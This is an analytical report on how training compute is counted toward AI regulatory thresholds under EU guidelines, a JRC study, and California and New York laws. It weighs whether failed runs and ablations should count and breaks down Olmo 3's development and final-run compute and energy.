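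It is unclear whether the unused runs in a parameter search count. The Olmo 3 team, for example, ran SFT at four learning rates and merged two of the resulting models. The other two runs probably fit the human-lessons exemption, since the developers discarded the weights and kept only the knowledge that other settings worked better. But choosing the best of several training runs closely resembles choosing the best 10 of 100 samples, and the Commission counts the rejected samples because the selection depended on them. The annex does not explain whether selection among runs should be treated differently, or why.

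Rejected samples are also treated differently from failed data experiments. If developers generate a million answers and train on 1,000 of them, the compute for the whole million counts, but if they judge all of the answers too poor to use, none of it needs to count. Motif's sampling to find prompts of suitable difficulty falls between these two cases. Later training used the resulting list of prompts, so the benefit did not come only from what the developers learned, and the compute probably counts under the general rule.

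Suppose two companies generate the same dataset with the same model, and only one publishes it. Under the exemption for public data, the other still has to count the compute used to generate it, though both companies' models learned equally from it. The Commission does not specify whether a company must also publish the rejected samples, or whether publishing after training is enough.

In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, which may follow smaller experimental runs. It counts everything the same provider later develops from that run as part of the same model, so DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 would be stages of a single model. The Commission does not explain whether that model's cumulative compute should include every branch or only the branch that led to a particular release.

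### Estimates, margins and changes in 2026

Providers have to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they obtained it. If the estimate is lower, the Commission expects them to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's lifecycle. An unexpectedly long reinforcement learning stage could therefore push a model planned at 9×10^24 FLOP over the threshold. This could happen even after release, although Recital 111 refers only to activities before deployment.

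A provider may estimate compute by any method, as long as its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission measures this margin against the reported figure, so an estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true value lies between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25. The true value could therefore be above the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the reported one is below it. This is possible for any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 10^25. The duty to notify before training depends on the estimated value, not on the top of the range.

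The Commission describes two methods, one based on hardware use and one on the model's architecture. The second includes the 6ND rule, where D is the number of training tokens. This rule is enough for pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts. A provider who applied only 6ND to the rollouts would report 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, when the true figure was at least 8. At 8, the true figure would be 33 per cent above the reported one, slightly outside the permitted margin if reinforcement learning were the only stage. If pretraining made up most of the total, the error would be well within the margin.

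The annex does not appear to have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another, but neither date is good evidence of a revised text. The law firm describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion and timetable as the original. Its April passage resembles the wording of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that introduces the 2025 document. The July date is exactly a year after the Commission's stated publication date of 18 July 2025, which suggests a slip in the year.

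The 10^25 threshold is more likely to change than the counting rules. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review of the threshold for that year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Mayer Brown's July account of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, mentions no change to the threshold.

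Providers may settle some of the open questions with officials in private, so decisions about individual pipelines may never become public. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes answers from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use formal powers when discussions fail.

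### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model, but another company that modifies the model can become a provider itself. As a guide, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

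The 6ND rule shows how high it is. If the original developer trained on D tokens and the modifier fine-tunes all the parameters on M tokens, the condition is

6NM > (1/3) × 6ND, or M > D/3.

For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion tokens of SFT to exceed a third of the pretraining compute. If rollouts count, reinforcement learning takes at least 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the limit falls to at most a quarter of the pretraining tokens, or 3.75 trillion. DeepSeek's reported post-training added 5.5 per cent to the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3-Base, so another company that did the same work on the same base would have stayed far below a third.

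The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. If modifiers don't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The fixed limit is stricter for very large models. Someone modifying a model known to have been trained with 10^26 FLOP could use up to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, which is ten times the fixed limit for a model with systemic risk.

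A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the additional duties, including notification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it mainly forward-looking.

### A different rule for sampled data

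In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a competing method for techniques whose status is unclear. A technique's computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. The editors state that the study does not represent the Commission's position.

The study's clearest example of the second question is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, a search through possible continuations took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting position took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the parameter updates would have omitted more than 99 per cent of the compute. The study counts the search because the positions depended on how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for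 training a different program. Rollouts in a language model's reinforcement learning also come from the current model and guide its next update, and the study's annex includes such loops.

Erben and colleagues reach a different conclusion about data for preference optimisation. Their example is the Allen Institute's Tülu 405B. Several outside models and the institute's own model answered a set of prompts, another model rated the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. Erben and colleagues classify the prompts, answers, ratings and pairs as reusable data, including the answers from the institute's own model, because other developers could train on them too. The probabilities that the model in training assigns to those answers are not reusable, and its forward passes count.

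Under this division, rejection sampling is classed as reusable. The study's annex recommends excluding the compute that generates reusable synthetic data and the compute that trained the generating model, so that only the final model's training on the data counts. The Commission would count every sample unless the data is public. If a developer draws ten answers of equal length and trains on one, the Commission's method gives 26 FLOP per parameter for each kept token, while the study's method gives 6.

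The study argues against counting the compute used to generate data, partly on grounds of fairness. If generation counted, a company that made its own data would have a higher total than one that bought the same data, though both models would be equally capable. The Commission's literal wording also avoids this problem, by counting generation for both companies, but it is harder to apply because the buyer may have no means of estimating that compute.

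DeepSeek reused the examples it sampled for R1 to train its six smaller models, but reusability is a weak reason to leave out the compute that produced them. The study counts a base model's pretraining in full, even though several releases can share that model. For predicting what a model can do, whether the compute improved that model matters more than whether it could have improved another.

The two questions can also conflict with the exclusion. Samples from a developer's latest checkpoint depend on the model's current state, so a literal reader could answer yes to the second question and count them. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning differ partly in how often the same steps are repeated. A developer might generate a large dataset once, keep the correct answers and train on them, or might repeat these steps with a new checkpoint after every batch. The first resembles reusable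 data and the second resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, but the study does not specify how many rounds separate the two. It acknowledges having limited insight into reinforcement learning for reasoning and says that definitive guidance would need more technical detail.

The study is more explicit than the Commission about experiments. It excludes "discarded branches or failed experiments" regardless of whether their benefit came through lessons people learned, so it would clearly leave out the unused Olmo 3 fine-tuning runs. For merged models, the study counts the shared base once and adds the separate training of each model in the merge.

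To reduce paperwork, the study would also let providers leave operations out of detailed tracking if those operations together used less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about a particular technique. Erben and colleagues derived this figure from the error in compute estimates. They compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates reduces the typical difference to about 1.18 times, which they rounded up to 20 per cent.

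That reasoning treats omissions like measurement error, but an omission always lowers the total, while an estimate can be too high or too low. The rule could also exempt an entire post-training pipeline from detailed tracking. R1's reported post-training compute is well below the limit, yet that training produced most of what distinguishes R1 from the base model.

The study is also inconsistent about how to average the two estimates. Its main text calls for the geometric mean and its annex for the harmonic mean. For estimates x and y, these are

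geometric mean = √(xy), harmonic mean = 2xy/(x + y).

The harmonic mean of two estimates is lower than the geometric mean unless the estimates are equal. For estimates of 1 and 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.18 and the harmonic mean is 1.17, a difference that hardly matters unless the result is near a threshold. If the parameter-based estimate is 8×10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based one is 1.3×10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^24, below it. The Commission adopted neither mean and lets providers choose one estimation method.

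### American laws and private standards

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could focus on fewer models. Lawmakers in California and New York used that number in their laws, but wrote much less about how to count compute toward it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name and leaves it to a general rule. Under SB 53, preference optimisation would count as fine-tuning or another material modification.

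The definition does not mention experiments, synthetic data, teachers or reward models. Its phrase "original training run" suggests the run that produced the model's weights, which would leave out ablations and abandoned attempts. Rollouts are easier to include, because reinforcement learning requires them. Rejection sampling is less certain, because it could be counted as part of fine-tuning compute or as data preparation.

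SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer has used or intends to use to train the model. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model should therefore not become a frontier developer just because the original run was large.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. The bill defined compute cost as the price of the final training run at average cloud rates, which excluded experiments. It did not define how to count operations, including whether to count those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. This responds to Epoch AI's complaint about distillation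 but does not add the teacher's compute to the student's total.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The 2025 wording therefore shows a different method, but it may not match what New York now requires.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. Erben and colleagues describe it as a consensus among several leading developers and based their annex on it. They judged that it needed additions to fully cover cumulative compute and newer training methods. Their additions include the two categories of direct parameter updates and processes that depend on the model's state.

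Epoch AI's public database of models is for researchers rather than regulators. It has one field for training compute and another for fine-tuning compute, so anyone comparing models needs to check which stages the training compute figure covers.

The table compares the legal and proposed rules. "Unclear" marks cases where the wording supports more than one reading.

| Kind of compute | European Commission, cumulative total | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 bill |
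|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| SFT and preference optimisation | Counts | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
| Reinforcement learning updates | Counts | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
| Rollouts | Counts under the general rule | Counts | Probably counts | Not specified |
| Rejection sampling, private data | Counts, with discarded samples | Excluded as reusable data | Unclear | Not specified |
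| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Separate training of merged models | Counts | Counts, with a shared base counted once | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Training teachers for distillation | Need not count | Excluded for teachers that generate data | Not mentioned | Not added, but a separate test covers some distilled models |
| Ablations and failed experiments | Need not count if only humans learnt from them | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded from cost; not specified for operations |
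| Unused runs from a parameter search | Unclear, probably need not count | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded from cost; not specified for operations |

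## Should failed runs and ablations be charged to a model at all?

Most of the rules described so far exempt runs that contributed only knowledge. Whether that exemption makes sense depends on how the total will be used: to predict what a model can do, decide whether legal duties apply, state a cost or measure an environmental impact.

### The case for leaving trials out

A discarded run leaves nothing in the released parameters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, the industry guidance on measuring training compute, omits discarded branches for this reason, since their information is "not explicitly included in the final model". A trial may show which learning rate works, but a second team could use the published rate with the same checkpoint and data and get practically the same model without repeating the trial.

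Including trials in a model's compute would give identical models different totals, sometimes through luck alone. Suppose two teams try the same ten settings in random order, only one setting works, and each team stops when it finds it. The search takes 5.5 runs on average, but one team might need a single run and the other all ten, which would make the second team's total for that stage ten times as high.

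Lessons from trials also benefit many models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop methods for pretraining open models such as Llama 3. One of these methods, FlashAttention, speeds up part of a language model's computation by moving less data through memory. Developing it took about 6.2×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Many companies that had no part in those experiments now use the method. Charging the experiments to the first model that benefited would be arbitrary, and charging them in full to every model that benefited would count the same compute many times.

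Competitors can benefit even when a developer publishes nothing. Denain and Wu point out that ideas also spread through rumours, a leading model's outputs and behaviour, and the knowledge that something is possible.

Some experiments are not part of developing a particular model for release, so their compute cannot be charged to one. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) trained 26 models to study how architectural details affect a model's later extension to long documents. This took about 170,000 H100-hours, more than the 147,000 H800-hours DeepSeek reported for R1, R1-Zero and their data. The researchers released the models and their intermediate checkpoints, hoping that reuse would spread the compute across more work.

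Finally, a rule that counts trials could discourage careful testing. A developer whose final runs took 9.6×10^24 FLOP could cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by using another 5×10^23 on ablations, including those that check whether a safety measure works. The easiest way to stay below the threshold would be to skip those ablations.

### The case for counting them

Without trials, the developers would have had to guess the recipe for the final run. Trials matter most for new kinds of model. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that the full development of Moshi's fairly conventional text model took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final training. For the much more novel main speech model, the ratio was about 40. Someone who saw only the final-run figures would miss most of that difference.

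But this argument covers fewer runs than it appears to. López-Rauhut and colleagues classify runs as failed when their results were too poor to help choose settings. These runs may have exposed a software fault, but the recipe did not depend on their scores. Ablations run only after the developers settled the design cannot have influenced it either. And if every experiment that informed the recipe counts, there is no obvious reason to count only the developer's own, since the recipe also relied on earlier projects and other people's papers.

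The demand to report trials goes back largely to Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, a position paper on the rising cost of AI research. They describe the cost of producing a result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H,

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling any of the three doubles the cost.

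If all the experiments are the same size and one of them becomes the final run, H equals the development multiplier. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification, because different settings can change the cost per example, and because it ignores how many times the model goes through the data. Most trials are also smaller than the final run. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the sizes of the trials as fractions of the final run, the multiplier is

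m = 1 + r₁ + r₂ + …

Estimating m requires the sizes of the experiments as well as their number. A hundred trials that each use 1/1,800 of the final run's compute raise m only to 1.06, while one abandoned full-size run raises it to 2. In Moshi's development, 13 per cent of the runs used nearly 89 per cent of the compute.

Schwartz and colleagues complain that researchers usually publish their best result without saying how many experiments led to it. They mention one project that trained more than 12,800 networks and another that tried 1,500 settings. Without these numbers, other researchers can't tell how much work it would take to reproduce or extend a result. They ask researchers to add up the operations in all their tuning experiments and to publish a curve of the best performance they would expect at each compute budget.

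That curve accounts for luck better than a total does. Even if a team found a good setting on its first attempt, the curve would show what a typical search of that length achieves. But to estimate the curve, the team has to run enough trials to see how much the results vary.

### Ten runs, one release

Trials are harder to dismiss as research when the developer releases the best of them. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, then starts ten reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint, each taking 2×10^24 FLOP. The developer tests the ten models, releases the best and deletes the others. Producing the released weights took 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but all ten runs with pretraining took 2.6×10^25, well above it.

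How much the nine deleted runs contributed depends on why the ten differed. If they differed only by chance, such as in the random order of the prompts, their test scores might follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run would then average 70, the best of ten about 71.5, and the best of a hundred about 72.5. The second tenfold increase in compute therefore brings a smaller gain than the first. Schwartz and colleagues likewise cite evidence that performance grows only logarithmically with the number of experiments.

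Some of the winner's lead may also come from luck in the test. If half the variance in the scores is due to the test rather than the models, the expected true lead falls from 1.5 points to about 0.8.

If the runs used ten different settings, the gain could be much larger. But most of it would come from finding the best setting, which the developer, or a competitor who learned it, could use in a single run next time.

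In both cases, the deleted runs were part of how this developer made the model. But adding their compute to the released model's total makes it look as if the model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as it did, when most of the compute in that total went into parameters that no longer exist.

If the developer averaged the weights of all ten models instead of choosing one, the total would change to 2.6×10^25 FLOP, because both the European Commission's guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues would count every run. Erben and colleagues note that merging usually brings diminishing returns, so the full count overstates what the merged model gained. A developer close to the threshold would have a reason to select one model rather than merge, even if merging worked slightly better.

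Schwartz and colleagues suggest stopping weak runs early, which would make the search use much less compute. If the developer compared the ten runs after a tenth of their length and continued only the best one, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as 1.9 full runs (10 × 0.1 for the comparison and 0.9 to finish). Even with every trial included, the total would be 9.8×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. This works only if early scores predict the final ones reasonably well.

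### Relabelling and safety work

Exempting trials gives developers a reason to describe more of their training as research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for compute and cost accounting standards, aimed at reducing gaming, avoiding discouraging responsible risk mitigation, and making counting consistent across companies and jurisdictions. The first principle is to count the compute upstream of the final system, and the paper warns that excluding discarded branches would invite gaming.

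Developers can't exclude a run whose weights passed into the release by calling it a trial. It remains on the weight lineage, so they would have to falsify records to hide it. But they can shift work from the final run to exploratory runs. Suppose a developer could reach the same capability with either one run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or 2×10^25 FLOP of exploratory training followed by a well-chosen final run of 9×10^24 FLOP. Exempting trials would favour the second option, which uses more than twice as much compute but keeps the official total below the threshold. It is unclear how often developers have such a choice, because a better recipe can only partly replace training.

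Counting trials would not end relabelling either, because someone would still have to decide which trials belong to which model. López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish research, which is open-ended experiments with designs and methods, from development, which uses structured searches to prepare for a particular final run. A company could describe trials as general research, run them before the project officially starts, or pay another company to run them. An auditor can use saved checkpoints to check whether one run inherited another's weights, but would have to judge the developer's intentions to decide what an experiment was for.

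Preventing gaming can also conflict with protecting safety work. Counting every trial includes experiments with safety measures, and exempting them requires a definition of safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training because it can also improve capabilities, and the two effects are hard to separate. Excluding all trials protects safety experiments without requiring anyone to identify them, but it gives developers the loophole that Casper and colleagues warn about.

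Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models. A trial would then count towards the same total no matter which of the developer's models it was for. This would remove much of the incentive to relabel runs. However, lawmakers would need a new threshold, because a company's combined compute is much larger than that of any one model.

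### Different answers for different purposes

Failed runs and ablations should be left out of a compute count used to predict what a model can do, because two identical models have the same abilities whatever their developers tried beforehand. Epoch AI already warns that a simple sum of pretraining and post-training compute may become a worse guide to capability, and adding discarded runs would make it less informative still. Choosing the best of several runs does affect the result, but developers can report this better by stating that the model was the best of ten than by adding FLOP to its total. Readers would then also know that its test scores may partly reflect luck. A company's spending on experiments may help predict how good its future training recipes will be, but this is a forecast about the company, not a particular model.

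Exploratory trials are hard to count toward a legal threshold because developers can't estimate their compute in advance. In the example, however, the developer could have stated the number, length and starting checkpoint of the ten runs beforehand. A rule could count full-length runs that are candidates for release and ignore smaller ablations. This would limit one way of hiding compute without discouraging most testing, but developers of equally capable models would still face different duties. Since the EU's threshold is meant to identify capable models, the case for leaving trials out is stronger, provided developers keep records of the runs they chose from.

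The objection about luck doesn't apply to cost, because the unlucky team did pay more. At $2 per H100-hour, with utilisation of 40 per cent in pretraining and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, the final runs in the example would cost about $19 million and all the runs about $119 million. Including the nine deleted runs multiplies the FLOP by 3.25 and the cost by about 6.1. The estimated cost for a competitor to copy the model could be as low as $19 million, since it should include only the trials the competitor would have to repeat.

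Every run also belongs in an environmental footprint. Wanting to protect careful testing is a reason to report ablations and safety experiments separately, so that readers can see what the electricity was for, but not a reason to omit them. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least a development multiplier alongside the figures for their final runs. This is much easier than publishing every experiment, although a single multiplier does not distinguish failed runs from useful ones. Because the lessons from these runs serve many models, it is unclear how to divide the footprint among them, but the total stays the same.

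### Dividing experiments between releases

Suppose a developer releases a large reasoning model, a small reasoning model and a chat model, each pretrained separately. Their final runs take 600,000, 200,000 and 200,000 GPU-hours. The developer also uses 1.2 million GPU-hours for experiments: 600,000 on pretraining for all three models, 540,000 on reinforcement learning for the two reasoning models, and 60,000 on fine-tuning the chat model. The table shows each model's total, in thousands of GPU-hours, under different ways of dividing the experimental compute.

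| Method | Large reasoning model | Small reasoning model | Chat model | Family total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Equal shares | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 2,200 |
| In proportion to final runs | 1,320 | 440 | 440 | 2,200 |
| Stage by stage, in equal shares | 1,070 | 670 | 460 | 2,200 |
| Whole family | Not divided | Not divided | Not divided | 2,200 |

An equal split is easy to calculate and gives each model 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. But it assigns the chat model part of the compute from reinforcement learning trials it never used. As with shared pretraining, another release would also lower every model's share, here to 300,000 GPU-hours, even if it were a trivial variant that needed no experiments.

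Dividing experimental compute in proportion to final-run compute removes most of the benefit of releasing a trivial variant, since a small final run receives only a small share. But every model gets the same multiplier, here 2.2, so readers can't tell from the figures which model was harder to develop. For Moshi, this method would have hidden the difference between ratios of 6.5 and 40. A model's share also depends on the length of the other models' final runs. If the developer extended the large model's run by 200,000 GPU-hours and left the small reasoning model unchanged, the small model's share of the experiments would still fall from 240,000 to 200,000 GPU-hours.

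Stage-by-stage charging divides the experiments at each stage among only the models that used that stage. Each model is charged for a third of the pretraining experiments, each reasoning model for half of the reinforcement learning trials, and the chat model for all of its own fine-tuning trials. This follows actual use most closely, but the developer still needs a rule for dividing each stage's experiments. Dividing them in proportion to final-run compute instead of equally would change the three totals to 1.365 million, 455,000 and 380,000 GPU-hours.

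The method also requires detailed records. Morrison and colleagues separate Olmo 3's development compute by stage, but they combine the two model sizes and the reasoning and instruction-following versions. A stage can also serve more than one release. Olmo 3's instruction-following models started from SFT on reasoning examples because this improved their performance in mathematics and code, so trials of that stage served both these models and the reasoning models.

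Ideally, the compute used for failed runs and ablations would be divided among models according to how much each benefited. Erben and colleagues consider a similar problem with models that generate training data for other models, and see no reliable way to convert an improvement in capability into an amount of compute. The same difficulty applies to experiments.

Another approach is to charge a model only for the compute the developer would have saved by not making it. López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish attributional environmental assessments, which assign impacts to a product, from consequential ones, which estimate what changes because the product exists. Their assessment of Moshi was attributional. In the example, dropping the chat model would have saved its final run and 60,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Dropping either reasoning model would have saved no experiments, because the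 other would still have required them. This approach helps a developer decide whether to make one more model, but it leaves 1.14 million GPU-hours of experiments not charged to any model.

Charging experiments to the whole model family counts each one once and avoids dividing them among individual models. This suits cost and environmental reporting because the family's total is a real quantity, while each model's share depends partly on convention. But the total can't be used to compare individual models, and it grows with the number of models in the family. The Frontier Model Forum recommends almost the opposite for regulation. When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, it says the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. This would reduce paperwork but reveal little about the other variants' compute.

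A family also needs a boundary in time, because experiments for one generation of models continue to inform the next. When Denain and Wu compare a company's spending with its releases, they match each period's spending to models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between development and release. With that method, experiments for a model still two years away would be charged to the current releases.

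## How much of Olmo 3's compute went into runs that were not released?

The Allen Institute for AI used about 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop and train Olmo 3, not counting the generation of training data. Development took 6,849,712 of these, or 82.2 per cent, and final runs took the other 1,485,329. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published in May 2026, gives these figures, with separate totals for each stage of post-training. Two of its three authors, Jacob Morrison and Noah Smith, also worked on Olmo 3.

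### What the researchers measured

All training and trials ran on Jupiter, a cluster of Nvidia H100 processors in Texas. The researchers recorded the processors' power draw more than once a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, and by 1.2 for cooling and other losses in the building. A processor drawing 600 watts therefore adds about 1,250 watts to the data centre's load. The factor of 1.74 is a general estimate from Epoch AI, but it applies equally to final runs and trials, so it doesn't affect the development share.

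Generating synthetic data took another 4,866,064 GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD processors. Each processor contains two dies, which the researchers counted as separate GPUs. They kept these hours out of the main total because a die and an H100 differ in computing power. Energy gives a rough comparison. At 200 watts per die, with the same overheads, data generation used about 2.03 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than the 1.95 gigawatt-hours for all the final runs.

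The team used the data for SFT and DPO, and used some of the generated answers only to find prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from. Morrison and colleagues don't separate the data used for the released models from the data the team discarded, so we can't assign these hours to final runs or development.

The 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 32-billion-parameter (32B) models each come in a reasoning version called Think and a version called Instruct that answers directly. At each size, both versions start from the same model, which went through pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension and SFT on reasoning examples. Think then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct went through a second SFT on shorter answers, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues call the stages common to both versions the shared base, although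 the last of these, SFT, is part of post-training.

### The final runs

The final runs divide between the shared bases and the four branches as follows. The energy figures include the overheads for servers and cooling.

| Part of the pipeline | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B shared base | 246,513 | 315.4 |
| 32B shared base | 1,120,912 | 1,514.7 |
| 7B Think, after the split | 10,046 | 8.5 |
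| 7B Instruct, after the split | 4,169 | 4.6 |
| 32B Think, after the split | 96,561 | 98.5 |
| 32B Instruct, after the split | 7,128 | 5.7 |
| All final runs | 1,485,329 | 1,947.3 |

An appendix to the paper breaks the same total down by stage, with separate figures for reinforcement learning's rollout generator and its trainer.

| Stage | 7B, GPU-hours | 7B, MWh | 32B, GPU-hours | 32B, MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
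| Pretraining | 234,475 | 304.0 | 1,050,287 | 1,422.7 |
| Mid-training | 4,848 | 5.0 | 29,058 | 40.5 |
| Long-context extension | 4,781 | 3.5 | 23,497 | 26.6 |
| SFT on reasoning | 2,409 | 2.9 | 18,070 | 24.9 |
| Think: DPO | 286 | 0.2 | 661 | 0.5 |
| Think: reinforcement learning, trainer | 4,880 | 2.2 | 27,400 | 12.1 |
| Think: reinforcement learning, generator | 4,880 | 6.1 | 68,500 | 85.8 |
| Instruct: SFT | 167 | 0.2 | 647 | 0.9 |
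| Instruct: DPO | 225 | 0.2 | 775 | 0.4 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning, trainer | 472 | 0.2 | 2,853 | 0.8 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning, generator | 3,305 | 4.1 | 2,853 | 3.6 |

Pretraining the 32B model took 71 per cent of all final-run GPU-hours, while post-training took 9 per cent, even including the shared SFT. The 32B figures for mid-training and for SFT on reasoning each cover two merged runs.

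Some of the time in the final runs did not advance the training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, its 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the table lists 1,050,287. Restarts after crashes and other engineering problems explain at least part of the difference. The gap was smaller for the 7B model, whose pretraining took 234,475 GPU-hours and would have taken about 214,000 at full speed. Because the researchers count repeated work within these runs as final, the development share may be slightly too low.

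### Development, stage by stage

The next table adds both model sizes and both versions together, and gives the development share and multiplier for each stage.

| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% | 39.9 |
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% | 14.1 |
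| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% | 14.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, generator | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% | 11.4 |
| All stages | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

The final-run figure for mid-training includes the long-context extension. Data-mixing experiments may also have helped the team choose the pretraining data, so the boundary between the first two rows is uncertain. Combining the rows is safer and gives a development share of 79.5 per cent and a multiplier of 4.9 for the base model.

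To see how much each stage contributes to the overall multiplier, let f be a stage's share of final-run compute and m its own multiplier. The overall multiplier is then a weighted average:

overall multiplier = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …

Pretraining contributes 2.74 of the 5.61, mid-training and data mixing 1.67, reinforcement learning 0.95, SFT 0.20 and DPO 0.05. DPO has one of the highest multipliers, but its final runs were so small that all the DPO trials together used less than 1 per cent of development compute. The runs also took little compute to repeat, and the team varied both the learning rate and the dataset size.

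The last SFT search before release tried four learning rates for the 32B model. The two runs left out of the merge took about 18,000 GPU-hours, only 7 per cent of SFT's development compute. Many of the other trials probably used smaller models, since Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models with 7B parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32B model.

Trials added more compute to the total in reinforcement learning than in any other post-training stage. The final reinforcement learning runs took about 115,000 GPU-hours, or 8 per cent of all final-run compute. With trials included, reinforcement learning took 1.41 million GPU-hours, or 17 per cent of all compute on Jupiter. This is 12.3 times the compute of the final runs, counting the trainer and generator together. The trials alone took 1.30 million GPU-hours, more than the final pretraining of the 32B model.

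### Why "roughly 5×"?

The researchers' figure of "roughly 5×" is for environmental impact, which depends more directly on energy than on GPU-hours. Development used 80.9 per cent of the energy, which gives a multiplier of 5.2, compared with 5.6 for GPU-hours. Its share of energy is lower than its share of GPU-hours because processors drew less power on average during development, about 580 watts compared with 630 in the final runs.

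Both multipliers leave out data generation. The researchers estimate carbon dioxide emissions of 647 tonnes for final runs, 2,757 for development and 675 for data generation. Including data generation raises the multiplier to 6.3. The 675 tonnes is a rough estimate because data generation ran on Frontier, in Tennessee, but the calculation uses the emissions per kilowatt-hour of Jupiter's electricity supplier in Texas.

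### Reasoning models and direct-answer models

After the split, training the 32B Think model used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times the 5,659 used to train the 32B Instruct model. Think used 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as Instruct. The energy gap is larger because generators draw more power than trainers and account for 71 per cent of Think's GPU-hours but only 40 per cent of Instruct's.

Nearly all of the gap between Think and Instruct comes from reinforcement learning. Think's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and its training took more steps than Instruct's. Its trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as Instruct's 564 million. Generating the rollouts took 87 per cent of the energy that Think used after the split.

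The generator's energy is less certain than most of the other figures. It works out to 600 watts per processor in all four final reinforcement learning runs, a value Morrison and colleagues describe as an estimate. A different wattage would change the ratio only slightly, because the difference in GPU-hours is so large.

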